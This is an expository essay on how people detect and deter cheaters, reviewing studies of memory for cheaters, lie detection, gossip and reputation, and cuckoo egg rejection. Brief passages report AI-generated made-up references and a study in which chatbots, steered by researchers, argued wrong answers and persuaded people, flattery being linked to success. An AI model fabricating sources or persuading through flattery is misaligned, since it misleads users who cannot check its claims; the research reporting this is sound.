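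The surprise account predicts that suspicious people will remember kindness well. Süssenbach, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2016), in *Trustworthy Tricksters*, showed 104 students faces with labels such as "scientist" or "trickster", followed by a good or bad deed. The students who most feared exploitation were better at remembering tricksters who had behaved well than those who had behaved badly. If human memory were specialised for storing cheaters, these students should have remembered the badly behaved tricksters better.

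Several other results count against such a system.

- Mieth and colleagues found the same preference for the unexpected in memory for household objects, such as a frying pan in a bathroom.
- In *Is Cooperative Memory Special?*, 48 people remembered who had cooperated no better than who had read a newspaper. Raising the penalty for forgetting a defection did not help.
- Bell and colleagues found that people repaid cheating no more reliably than they repaid cooperation.

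The case for a specialised memory rests mainly on the source-memory advantage for cheaters, but surprise can explain that advantage wherever people expect honesty. The researchers who found it warn in *How Adaptive Is Memory for Cheaters?* against treating it as proof of a special mechanism. Mieth and colleagues do allow that separate mechanisms could follow similar principles. None of this refutes Cosmides and Tooby on the card puzzles, since people could spot violations with a specialised mechanism and remember them with ordinary memory.

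If surprise makes cheaters memorable, memory depends on how much cheating people expect, which may lag behind how much there is. People who still expected honesty would remember cheaters well even after cheating had become common. Once their expectations caught up, they would remember individual cheaters less well but guess "cheater" more often, and be right more often.

An experiment on advertising, reported in *Coping with high advertising exposure*, found only part of this. Some participants saw three adverts for every trustworthy statement, and others saw the reverse ratio. Those who saw more adverts guessed "advert" more readily, but they also remembered better where statements came from. Frequent exposure to an untrustworthy source therefore does not always weaken memory for it.

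### Keeping track of many partners

Tit for tat requires people to remember each partner's last move. Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues (2011) tested this ability in *Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies*. They paid 216 people to recall whether each of 5, 10 or 15 simulated partners had cooperated last time. People were wrong 9.5% of the time with five partners, 22.5% with ten and 24.0% with fifteen, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They remembered defections no better than cooperation.

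These errors lead tit-for-tat players to punish partners who cooperated and forgive some who cheated. If two such players each misremember 22.5% of moves, their rate of cooperation falls from 100% in the first round to 78% in the second and 58% by the fourth. In the ten-round game described earlier, memory errors greatly raise the share of players who must use tit for tat before it beats cheating.

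| Last moves misremembered | Share of tit-for-tat players needed to beat cheating | Largest share of cheats it can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 94% |
| 9.5%, as with five partners | 17% | 83% |
| 22.5%, as with ten partners | 57% | 43% |

With ordinary memory and ten partners, then, tit for tat fails once cheats approach half the population.

Stevens and colleagues got a bleaker result from a simulation of nine competing strategies, in which more successful strategies left more copies. When agents forgot as often as people with 10 or 15 partners do, a strategy that always defects took over in about 83% of runs, and one that never forgives a defection took over in the other 17%. Only 6.2% of moves were cooperative. Even when agents remembered as well as people with five partners, only 12.8% were.

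The task may be even harder in real life, where the average social network has about 125 people, according to an estimate from English Christmas card lists that Stevens and colleagues cite. But they doubt that people use tit for tat at all. It is easier to remember that someone is generally reliable than what they did on a particular day, and an occasional mistake about one move then does little damage. Volstorf's participants had ten meetings to form such an impression, and their cooperation with cooperative partners rose from 40.8% in the first round to 71.0% in the tenth.

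The memory load depends on how people store the information. If they track every partner's moves, the load grows with the number of partners, regardless of what share cheat. If they remember only the cheaters or only the cooperators, whichever group is smaller, the load is greatest when half the partners cheat.

Volstorf's experiment could not show whether remembering cheats makes them rarer, because its defectors were programs that kept defecting however often people refused them. The simulation by Stevens and colleagues let unsuccessful strategies die out, and when memory was accurate, the unforgiving strategy usually drove out the cheats. At human error rates the cheats usually won, so forgetting can undo the process that would have kept them rare.

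Volstorf's participants had no trouble recognising partners they knew to be programs, which suggests that people could keep track of AI counterparts too. But each program kept the same face, name and strategy throughout, and whoever deploys an AI can change all three.

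## Judging whether a speaker is lying

In the card puzzles, subjects could trust every card, and in the memory experiments they learned directly what each partner had done. In ordinary life, often the only evidence that someone has kept a bargain is that person's word, so people also have to judge whether a speaker is honest.

Psychologists test how well people detect lies by recording speakers as they lie or tell the truth and asking others to judge which they are doing. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged 4,435 speakers. The judges did not know the speakers, had no training or equipment, and had to decide on the spot. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They believed 61% of the truths they heard and 53% of the lies.

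Bond and DePaulo caution against dismissing people's ability to detect lies, because an effect of this size is ordinary in social psychology. Judges were more accurate when they could hear a speaker than when they could only see one. Speakers who were motivated to be believed seemed more deceptive.

Judges' accuracy clusters tightly around 54% across studies. The communication researcher Levine suggests in *Deception and Deception Detection* that a few people are such bad liars that they usually give themselves away, while how honest most others look has little to do with whether they are telling the truth. Judges who guessed about everyone else would reach 54% if about one in six liars were transparent.

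### Believing by default

In Levine's first experiment on deception, done in graduate school, the researchers made some subjects highly suspicious, but even those subjects still believed most of what they heard. Levine first attributed this to lazy thinking, but later decided that the tendency to believe others was useful and built a theory around it.

According to truth-default theory, people assume that what others tell them is honest, usually without considering that it might be false. Suspicion needs a trigger, such as a motive to lie, a contradiction or a warning from a third party. Levine argues in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that this default is useful because communication could not function without it and most people are honest most of the time. Surveys by Levine and colleagues suggest that a small number of people tell most of the lies.

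The 54% figure comes from experiments that ask subjects whether someone is lying, which puts them on the alert. Without such a prompt, people catch almost no lies, according to *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021). For example, psychologists often have research assistants pose as fellow subjects, and the real subjects almost never suspect them.

Outside the laboratory, people discover most lies afterwards, through a confession or evidence, and very rarely by watching the liar. In *Automated Trust* (2026), Levine applies the theory to AI, beginning with students who used references that an AI had made up. A made-up reference looks like a real one, so nobody has a reason to look it up.

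### How accuracy depends on the share of lies

If people are better at recognising truths than lies, their overall accuracy depends on how many of the messages are true. Hee Sun Park and Levine put this into a formula in 2001. Let *h* be the share of messages that are honest, *T* the accuracy for truths and *L* the accuracy for lies. Then

accuracy = *T* × *h* + *L* × (1 − *h*).

In 2006, Levine and colleagues tested the formula with eight different mixtures of messages, from all lies to all truths. Their subjects correctly judged 67% of truths and 34% of lies. The formula then gives these results for 100 messages:

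| Honest messages | Accuracy | Lies believed | Honest messages rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 64% | 7 | 30 |
| 50 | 51% | 33 | 17 |
| 10 | 37% | 59 | 3 |

These subjects believed 67% of truths and 66% of lies, so they could barely tell the two apart. They believed about two-thirds of messages whatever the share of lies, so their accuracy fell from 64% to 37% as that share rose. The number of lies they believed rose in direct proportion to the number they heard.

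When 90% of messages are honest, a person who believes everything is right 90% of the time, compared with 64% for someone who judges each message. Bond and DePaulo's figures imply that, if every mistake matters equally, judging case by case beats both believing everyone and believing no one only when between about 46% and 55% of messages are honest. Above that range, believing everyone does best, so the truth-default helps only while lies are in the minority. Most experiments use an even mixture, which is inside that range. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data, focusing on what these 50–50 base rates imply.

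In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014) tested whether people judge honesty better in a real conversation, where they can ask questions and watch the speaker react. In all three of their experiments, with 120, 205 and 243 people, accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of honest messages (average correlation 0.61). It made no difference whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched, or whether they already knew the speaker.

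Judee Burgoon, who helped develop a rival theory in which liars and listeners continually adjust to each other, rejected the test in *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model* (2015). Burgoon argued that the formula describes accuracy without explaining it and that the experiments rested on a faulty idea of interactive deception, and also cited data in which listeners' judgements tracked how deceptive the messages were. Park and Levine replied in *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory* (2015), using Burgoon's own data to argue that people are insensitive to whether others are lying.

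Burgoon is right that the formula explains nothing by itself, since it is arithmetic and would hold for any fixed *T* and *L*. The experiments also show that *T* and *L* stay roughly the same when the share of lies changes. If people had noticed that lies were common and become more suspicious, their accuracy would have been above the straight line where most messages were lies. But a laboratory session may give people little chance to notice how common lies are.

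### What suspicion costs

Warning people about deception makes them better at recognising lies and worse at recognising truths. Levine reports that these effects cancel out when lies and truths are equally common, but they don't cancel out in other mixtures. Suppose a warning raises accuracy for lies by ten percentage points and lowers accuracy for truths by the same amount. If 90 messages in 100 are honest, a warned listener catches one more lie and rejects nine more honest messages. If only ten are honest, the listener catches nine more lies and rejects one more honest message.

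Whether suspicion is worthwhile depends on the harm each mistake does. When a statement has a 10% chance of being a lie, rejecting it is worthwhile only if believing a lie is more than nine times as harmful as rejecting a truth. That may be true of a request to transfer one's savings, but is unlikely to be true of a colleague's account of the weekend.

In *ALIED*, Street (2015) explains the lean towards belief differently, proposing that people look first for clues about the particular statement, such as a confession. When those clues are weak, as they usually are, people rely on what they know about the situation. They lean towards "true" among friends because friends mostly tell the truth, and towards "lie" with a salesperson if salespeople have often lied to them. Street cites evidence that police officers, who expect lies, lean towards disbelief, and that people can judge that someone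 is lying as quickly as they can judge that someone is honest. That would be surprising if the mind always started from belief.

Street also objects that truth-default theory has no complete list of triggers, so its supporters can call anything that leads to suspicion a trigger. Levine has never found a bias towards disbelief in his own data. The setting may explain the disagreement. In *Generative AI Decreases Believability*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) found that participants were slightly more inclined to judge online news false than true. They concluded that lessons about generative AI could further undermine belief in genuine news, so they need careful design.

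If Street is right, people can adapt when lies become common. But a general lean towards disbelief only makes them believe fewer messages, and the ones they still believe are no more reliable, even if their overall accuracy rises. A listener who cannot tell lies from truths, but knows that 90% of messages are lies and so rejects 90% at random, is right 82% of the time, compared with 37% for Levine's subjects at the same base rate. Yet out of 100 messages, this listener on average still accepts ten, nine of which are lies, and disbelieves nine of the ten honest speakers.

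### Checking the source and the content

Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues are more optimistic about human judgement. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), they argued that communication would not have lasted if listeners had no protection against being misled. People therefore check whether the speaker is competent and well disposed towards them, and whether the content fits what they already believe. This vigilance is compatible with trust, just as pedestrians can trust others not to bump into them while still paying some attention to the people around them. Mercier later argued in a book that people are much less gullible than is commonly thought.

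The 54% figure does not refute this, because most of the experiments behind it leave out the information such checks would use. The speaker is a stranger with no track record, and the judge knows little about the subject. Street describes experiments in which people who knew the motive behind a statement were almost always right, and people who knew the facts of a crime were better at detecting lies about it.

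An experiment with AI advisers tests this more directly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot before answering again. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with one group, the wrong answer every time with another, and the right answer half the time with a third. The fifth conversation showed how much people still relied on it.

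| | Persuaded by a chatbot that had always been right | Persuaded by one that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| People never learned the correct answer | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people judged the chatbot's reliability rather well. They relied on it heavily at first, then withdrew their trust as the feedback revealed its mistakes. Without feedback, they could not tell a good adviser from one that had misled them every time. Judging its arguments helped them little either, because the chatbot was more persuasive when it argued for the truth only if people were already confident of their answer. The questions were hard enough that students in a preliminary test got just 47% right, so most people knew little they could check the arguments against.

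The share of misleading conversations in this experiment ranged from none to all, so the results bear directly on whether vigilance depends on deception being rare. People who had feedback were well protected even from a chatbot that misled them every time, because four exposed mistakes in a row are hard to overlook. The protection failed when the mistakes stayed hidden. Frequent deception can therefore make a bad source easier to identify, if people find out about the deception and can recognise the source when they meet it again.

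Jones and colleagues also compared chatbots with human advisers in a separate experiment with feedback. People relied on the chatbots 83% of the time and on the humans 65% of the time, and a record of good advice raised trust in the chatbots more than in the humans. A deployer could use good advice to build up trust before exploiting it. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, though this is only a correlation. These results can be explained without assuming that fluent AI escapes people's vigilance altogether.

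### Faces and first meetings

A listener who could predict who was likely to cheat might not need to detect lies. In 1993, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let small groups of strangers talk for half an hour before they played a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. The players predicted one another's choices better than chance. Talking gave them far more information than seeing a face would have, and it let them make promises.

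Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues reported in 2013 that people could judge trustworthiness from photographs slightly better than chance, but only when the pictures were cropped to hide hair and clothing. Later tests have given this little support. Bastian Jaeger and colleagues found in 2022 that people's decisions to trust were unrelated to whether the person pictured was trustworthy, with or without cropping. People still go by appearances. In the memory experiments, participants guessed that shifty-looking partners had cheated.

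### Retouched video and avatars

AI can now alter or replace a speaker's face during a video call. If faces give liars away, this should make lies harder to detect. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026) tested this with 2,000 Americans, who each watched six clips of people describing someone they knew. Three descriptions were true and three were lies. Some clips were unaltered, some gave the speaker smoother skin, better lighting and an artificial background, and some replaced the speaker with an animated avatar. In half of the experiment each participant saw only one kind of clip, and in the other half everyone saw a mixture.

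| | Original | Retouched | Avatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust (0 to 1)**: one kind of clip | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Mixture | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| **Confidence (0 to 1)**: one kind of clip | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Mixture | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| **Judged to be telling the truth**: one kind of clip | 60% | 58% | 62% |
| Mixture | 60% | 58% | 58% |
| **Correct judgements**: one kind of clip | 52% | 51% | 54% |
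| Mixture | 54% | 52% | 53% |

People trusted speakers with avatars less, especially when other speakers showed their real faces. In that case, retouching also lowered trust slightly, and both avatars and retouching made people less sure of their judgements. But people did not accuse the altered speakers of lying significantly more often, and their accuracy in judging who was lying did not change significantly.

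Participants relied on different cues when judging an avatar. The share who said that gaze and eye contact had influenced them fell from 42% with original clips to 17% with avatars, while the share who relied on how fluently the person spoke rose from 33% to 52%. If eyes and expressions had been giving liars away, losing those cues should have made their judgments less accurate.

However, people's accuracy was not far above chance, so it had little room to fall. Navajas Fernández and colleagues offered a bonus for judging at least five clips correctly, and 289 people earned it, compared with about 219 expected from guessing. The study was large enough to detect a change in accuracy of three to five percentage points, but could easily have missed a change of one or two points.

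Avatars lost more than twice as much trust when they appeared beside real faces as when they did not. This suggests that some of the distrust comes from standing out and might fade if avatars became normal. However, all of the speakers were human, and the experiment kept the share of liars at half. It shows how altered video affects judgement, but it does not show what would happen if people who used avatars lied more often.

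### Asking an algorithm who is lying

People who cannot detect lies themselves might let software do it. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues collected true and false statements about people's weekend plans and trained a language model to classify them, which it did correctly 67% of the time. They then told 2,040 people that half of the statements were lies and asked each person to judge one. Judges earned a bonus for a correct answer, and a writer who was accused could lose theirs.

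| | Accused the writer | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 19% | 46% |
| Everyone saw the algorithm's verdict | 30% | 56% |
| Verdict available for £0.05 | 32% | 51% |
| Those who bought it | 58% | 58% |
| Those who did not | 20% | 47% |

Without the algorithm, people accused only 19% of the writers, even though they knew half were lying. About a third were willing to pay for the algorithm's verdict. When the verdict was "lie", 85% of these buyers made the accusation, compared with 40% of the people who were shown the verdict without asking for it. In another group, people could ask for a verdict but never received one. Those who asked made accusations in 28% of cases and those who didn't in 21%, a difference that was not statistically significant. So a general tendency to accuse people does not explain most of the buyers' higher accusation rate.

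Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that an algorithm lets accusers shift responsibility onto it. The buyers also tended to think the algorithm detected lies better than people do, and in this experiment it did. Both motives could become more common as the tools improve.

People resist an algorithm's accusations that someone is lying, even when it is much better than they are at detecting lies. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people statements about events such as accidents and operations, together with verdicts from a fictitious AI model. The model was right 54% of the time for some participants and 89% for others. On a 100-point scale, people moved its "lie" verdicts an average of 19 points towards honesty, but moved its "true" verdicts only five points towards lying.

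The more confident the model was that someone had lied, the further people departed from its verdict. This is partly because a verdict near one end of the scale leaves more room for disagreement than one near the middle. But confident verdicts of "true" also leave more room, and for those, disagreement did not grow with the model's confidence.

This resistance made the accurate model less useful. Given one true and one false statement chosen at random, the model alone would rate the true one as more honest 90% of the time, but people who had seen its verdicts would do so only 76% of the time. Participants who thought they were better than the model at detecting lies departed further from its verdicts.

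General-purpose chatbots have their own biases as judges. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, since replaced by newer models, on recordings from earlier human studies. It judged that 72% of people talking about their friends were honest, but that more than three-quarters of those questioned about cheating were lying. On one set of interviews, which humans judge correctly more than 70% of the time, its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the share of liars was realistic.

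Testing on an even mixture of lies and truths also makes the better algorithms' accusations look more reliable than they would be where lies are rarer. Von Schenk's model caught 81% of lies but wrongly flagged 47% of truths. With half of the statements false, 63% of its accusations were correct. If only 10% were false, it would accuse about eight liars and 42 honest people in every 100 speakers, so just 16% of its accusations would be correct. At that rate of lying, even a model that was right about 89% of lies and 89% of truths would be wrong in slightly more than half of its accusations. The reluctance to accuse that lowered the accuracy of Loconte's participants would then protect many honest people from false accusations.

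## Gossip and reputation in human groups

People who cannot tell whether a stranger is honest can ask someone who has dealt with the stranger. Researchers use "gossip" to mean any talk, whether kind or not, about a person who is absent or unaware of it. Gossip about one person's bad experience can protect others.

Gossip can also deter cheating. Tit for tat works only if the same two people meet again. Under indirect reciprocity, people decide whether to help someone based on how that person treated others, so someone who cheats a person they will never see again may still be refused help by others who hear about it.

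### How well people must know each other

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, worked out when this is enough to make helping worthwhile. Suppose that a helper gives up *c* and the recipient gains *b*, which is larger. Nearly everyone helps unless they know that the other person cheats, and *k* is the chance that they know a person's reputation. Over one turn as giver and one as receiver, a helper gains *b* − *c*. A lone cheat gives nothing and gets help only from people who haven't heard, which is worth *b*(1 − *k*) on average. Helping therefore does better if

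*k* > *c*/*b*.

Suppose that giving help loses the helper 1 point and gains the recipient 4. Helping then earns more than cheating only if people know more than 25% of the reputations they need. A helper who is helped in return gains 3 points overall. A cheat, who accepts help but gives none, gains an average of 3.6 points if 10% of people know about the cheating and refuse to help, but only 2 if half of them do.

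Nowak and Sigmund also simulated 100 agents who each began with a score of zero, gained a point whenever they helped and lost one whenever they refused. Each agent had its own minimum score for the partners it would help, and agents with higher payoffs left more offspring. Agents averaged only 2.5 interactions per generation. The strategies were a random mix at first, but by generation 166 every agent followed the same rule of helping anyone whose score was not negative.

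When the simulation included occasional mutations, cooperation rose and collapsed in endless cycles. Agents who refused to help cheats drove them out. With few cheats left, agents who helped everybody could spread by chance, and the cheats came back to exploit them. Cooperation was more stable when cheats tried to invade more often. This defence can therefore fail when cheats have been too rare, because a group that never meets one may stop checking.

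### Acting on other people's accounts

The simulated agents knew each other's scores exactly, whereas people often know only what others tell them. Sommerfeld (2008), in *Behaviour from an Evolutionary Point of View*, describes an experiment, first published with three colleagues in 2007, that tested how much information about a person's reputation is kept when someone puts it into words. In groups of nine, 126 biology students repeatedly chose whether to give up €1.25 so that another player would receive €2. They sometimes saw six of that player's past decisions and at other times saw only a comment of up to 50 characters, written by someone who had seen past decisions. Players were paired so that they could not directly repay anyone who had helped them.

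The comments were honest, in that players who had helped more often got more positive ones. Readers also helped more often when a comment struck them as more positive. But the comments conveyed little of a player's real record. According to the trend lines, students who saw the decisions helped 27% of the players who had always refused and 79% of those who had always helped. When students had only a comment to go on, the figures were 48% and 60%, and the link between a player's real record and the help they received was no longer statistically significant.

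The researchers then showed students six real decisions together with an invented comment, such as "generous player!" or "nasty miser". The students knew the comment described the decisions in front of them, so it added no information. They still helped 75% of the time with a positive comment, 62% with no comment and 50% with a negative one. In another round, the invented comment described the person who had written the gossip. That made no significant difference, so students apparently did not discount gossip from someone with a bad reputation.

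Hearing gossip from several people helps. In *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness*, Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski (2008) repeated the game with 132 students and sometimes showed them three comments by different writers.

| What students saw | Helped players who had helped once in six | Helped players who had helped every time |
|---|---|---|
| The six decisions | 37% | 80% |
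| One comment | 26% | 75% |
| Three comments | 16% | 84% |

Three comments distinguished generous people from selfish ones better than the record did. Sommerfeld and colleagues suggest that people don't like to depart from their group's opinion. The figures are rough because each trend line rests on only six averages. A single comment was also more informative than in the earlier experiment, possibly because every writer had seen six decisions instead of sometimes only two.

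When the researchers supplied the comments, students followed the majority. They helped 32% of the time after two negative comments and one positive one, and 71% of the time after two positive comments and one negative one. One false comment therefore does little damage if the others are true. But Sommerfeld and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in the experiment stood to gain by lying.

### Shutting people out

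A warning is more useful if people can act on it. Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, combined gossip with ostracism, or exclusion from the group. In each round, 216 people playing in groups of four received 10 points each and chose how many to put into a common fund, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. Players got back only half a point for each point they gave, so the selfish choice was to give nothing.

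Everybody played three versions of the game, each lasting six rounds, and joined a new group after every round. In the gossip version, players could send a note about one member of their group to that member's next group. In the ostracism version, the new group could also vote to exclude someone for a round. Exclusion took two votes, and the excluded player earned nothing for that round.

| Version | Points given in six rounds, out of 60 | Points given in the first round, out of 10 | Giving over time |
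|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 17.5 | 4.9 | Fell |
| Gossip | 29.8 | 6.0 | Fell |
| Gossip and ostracism | 42.9 | 6.8 | Rose |

Players used more than 80% of their chances to send a note, and the less someone had given, the more notes others wrote about them. Gossip alone raised giving, but giving still declined over time. Feinberg and colleagues suggest that news of a low contributor can make people fear exploitation and give less themselves. If so, even an accurate warning about one cheat could lead others to stop cooperating.

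When groups could ostracise players, many of the selfish ones began to give more. Players who gave less than half of their points in the first round gave an average of 2.7 points in that round and 7.8 by the sixth. Players whom a group had excluded gave about 2.9 points more when they returned, while other players gave only 0.3 more. Some of that difference is probably because the excluded players had given little before, so they had more room to increase.

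This experiment is the clearest evidence that a human defence can make cheating rarer, but the result depended on the rules of the game. Players kept the same code letter for all six rounds, so nobody could escape a bad reputation by taking a new name. The groups also never voted to exclude their highest contributor, although two cheats in a group of four would have had enough votes to exclude an honest member.

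Exclusion also has a drawback, since an excluded player adds nothing to the fund. Earnings in the ostracism version suffered early on, and individual players did not earn more than in both other versions until the fifth round. A shorter game might have ended before earnings improved.

### Gossip in daily life

The anthropologist Robin Dunbar has proposed that gossip helps people keep track of those who exploit others. But when he and his colleagues listened to everyday conversations in the 1990s, very little of the talk was critical of anyone.

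For *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues (2021) texted 309 people in the Netherlands four times a day for ten days, asking each time about the latest gossip they had passed on or heard. Of the 5,284 reports, 14.8% were about someone breaking a social norm or rule. About 36% were negative, 33% positive and 32% neutral.

Gossip can still help people guard against cheats. About 61% of the reports included information about the person's trustworthiness, and it is useful to know who is reliable as well as who isn't. People who heard that someone was trustworthy were more willing to help that person and less inclined to avoid them, although the study measured only their intentions.

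In a study by Dores Cruz and colleagues, people believed nearly all the gossip they heard. They rated its truth 6.37 out of 7 on average and called 63% of it "definitely true". They were only slightly more sceptical when the speaker and the subject had conflicting interests. This looks much like the truth-default that Levine describes, a tendency to believe statements in general. The researchers did not measure whether the gossip was true, so people may have been right to believe it.

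The number of people who had told them the same thing also made no detectable difference. In *Psychological adaptations for assessing gossip veracity*, Hess and Hagen (2006) found that people reading about an imaginary workplace believed gossip more when it came from more sources. The two results may be compatible, because belief in the Dutch study was already so high that more sources could hardly raise it.

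The Dutch participants mostly gossiped with people they were close to about people they were less close to. On a 100-point scale, they valued their relationship with the other gossiper at 71 and with the subject at 48. When the gossip concerned a broken norm, both gossipers tended to value the subject even less. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* points out that gossip is risky if the subject finds out who has been talking, so this pattern makes sense as protection. But it probably also means that a cheater's friends hear about the cheating later than others do, and in a kinder version.

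### Lies and disagreements

Gossip can explain cooperation only if it contains real information, as *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* notes. Cheats have reason to praise themselves and their friends, and ambitious people have reason to smear their rivals. Such self-serving gossip does not promote cooperation, according to *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*.

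The harm the liars do depends on how many there are. Suppose every false report is the opposite of the truth, the reports are independent, and listeners follow the majority, as the students did.

| Reports that are false | Listener misled after one report | After three | After nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 90% |

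Listening to more people protects the listener against cheaters while most reports are true, but makes the listener's judgements less accurate once most are false.

Liars may not have to outnumber honest people, because a few who talk a great deal can supply most of the reports a listener hears. Honest people can also repeat a lie. If five friends pass on a story they all heard from the same liar, the listener seems to have five sources but has only one. In the Dutch study, about a quarter of the gossip did not come from first-hand experience.

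Honest people can cause trouble too, if they disagree about who is honest. Suppose everyone judges everyone else correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Any two people will then disagree about a third person 18% of the time. If Ann refuses to help Bob because she thinks he is a cheat, a neighbour who thinks Bob is honest will conclude that Ann is selfish. The neighbour may then refuse to help Ann, and the disagreement will spread because everyone who thinks well of Ann will see that refusal as unjustified.

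According to the summary of research on private opinions in *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026), disagreement about reputations can undermine cooperation, and no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable if people's opinions are statistically independent of one another. Christian Hilbe and colleagues studied this problem in 2018.

Gossip makes opinions less independent. If people in the example each followed the majority of three separate accounts, and each account was right 90% of the time, their opinions would be right 97% of the time and any two people would disagree about 5% of the time. Wu reports that Kawakatsu and colleagues have worked out how much gossip a population needs before its members agree well enough to keep cooperating. But a group can agree and still be wrong. If everyone has heard the same lie about an honest person and condemned them for it, that person may have nobody left to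 turn to.

### The cost of keeping watch

Keeping up with reputations takes time. *Indirect Reciprocity With Negative Assortment and Limited Information Can Promote Cooperation* (Brush, Brännström and Dieckmann, 2018) models groups in which doing so lowers an agent's payoff. Some agents always help, some never do, and some, called discriminators, help according to what they have observed. Discriminators can watch only part of the group and sometimes forget what they have seen.

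In an example from Brush and colleagues, agents played ten rounds in which giving help lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and receiving it raised the payoff by 10. Cooperation was stable when discriminators gave up a total payoff of 0.005 for their information. At 0.035 some cheats survived alongside the other agents, and at 0.065 cheats took over completely. These small losses matter because discriminators compete with agents who help everyone and give up nothing for information. When cheats are rare, recognising them brings little benefit, so even a small loss puts discriminators at a disadvantage. As the number of discriminators falls, the group loses its protection against cheats.

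More information could also increase cheating, even in the model without information costs. As discriminators observed and remembered more, they recognised more of the agents who always helped and gave them more help. Those agents multiplied and displaced discriminators until too few remained to keep cheats out. Observing still more of the group eventually removed the cheats again in that model, but let them take over when information costs were high enough.

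Passing information on also takes effort and mostly benefits other people, but some people seem willing to do it anyway. In five of the six rounds of the ostracism game, players who had given more than their group's average were more likely to send notes. In 2024, Xinyue Pan and colleagues also proposed a selfish reason to gossip. In their model, people treat known gossips better because gossips can affect their reputations, so gossiping benefits the gossip and spreads.

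### When cheats or strangers are common

Nowak and Sigmund's condition compares helpers with a lone cheat. If cheats are already common, people need to know more. Let *s* be the share of cheats, and suppose that nobody thinks worse of a person for refusing to help a known cheat. Helpers then do better than cheats if

*k* > *c* / (*b*(1 − *s*) + *cs*).

With the earlier costs and benefits, and with each person able to keep up with 50 reputations, the formula gives these limits:

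| Share of cheats | Reputations people must know | Largest group that can manage it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 25% | 200 |
| 50% | 40% | 125 |
| 80% | 63% | 80 |
| 90% | 77% | 65 |

Reputation can sustain cooperation even when cheats aren't rare, but the more cheats there are, the better informed everyone else must be. A good reputation brings less benefit when few people are left to reward it, and helpers waste more help on cheats they haven't heard about. Staying well informed is also harder in large groups, even if cheats are rare, because each person hears about a smaller share of the people they meet. Memory and the time available for talking both limit how many reputations a person can use.

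The assumption that nobody blames people for refusing a cheat is also optimistic. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulation, every refusal lowered an agent's score, whoever it refused. If a careful person refused every cheat and helped everyone else, an observer who saw only her latest decision would mistake her for a cheat 10% of the time if 10% of her partners were cheats, and 80% of the time if 80% were. In the second case, her reputation would be hardly better than theirs. To judge her fairly, observers would also need to know whom she had refused and why, and the group most needs that extra information when cheats are common.

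People may also hesitate to believe that someone is thoroughly bad. In Sommerfeld and colleagues' study, students who read three negative comments about someone helped 44% of the time, more often than those who read two negative comments and one positive one. The sample was too small to be sure of this difference, but if it is real, people would be too lenient wherever most reports are negative and deserved.

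Gossip also cannot establish cooperation in a group where everybody cheats. In the model by Brush and colleagues, such a group was always stable, however much the discriminators could observe, because a few newcomers who tried to cooperate would find almost nobody to reward them.

Where most people cheat, people could use gossip to identify the honest ones instead of the cheats, because there are fewer of them to remember. Someone who can remember 50 reputations could then keep track of every honest person in a group of 250 where 80% cheat. Honest strangers would need someone to vouch for them, but the 200 cheats could also falsely vouch for one another if they agreed to do so.

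## Cuckoo hosts and the point at which rejecting impostors pays

How a defence changes with the number of impostors is easier to measure in birds than in people, because biologists can count the impostors. The common cuckoo is a brood parasite, which means it lays its eggs in other birds' nests and leaves these hosts to raise its young. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes how a female removes one egg from the nest and lays her own in its place in less than ten seconds. Her chick hatches first and pushes the hosts' eggs out of the nest. The hosts then feed it for about five weeks, even as it grows to six times their own weight.

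A host could prevent all this by throwing out the cuckoo's egg, but that egg often closely resembles the host's eggs, so the bird may throw out one of its own by mistake.

### The acceptance threshold

Let *p* be the share of nests that contain a cuckoo egg. If there is one in the nest, a host that tries to reject it does better than a host that accepts everything, by an amount *B*. If there isn't, the host that tries to reject does worse, by an amount *C*, because it sometimes throws out its own eggs. On average, rejecting instead of accepting changes the host's success by

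*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

This is positive, so rejecting pays, when

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold. Scharf et al. (2020) trace the idea to the biologist Reeve's 1989 models of how animals should balance wrongly accepting against wrongly rejecting. The earlier example of a listener deciding whether to reject a possible lie followed the same rule.

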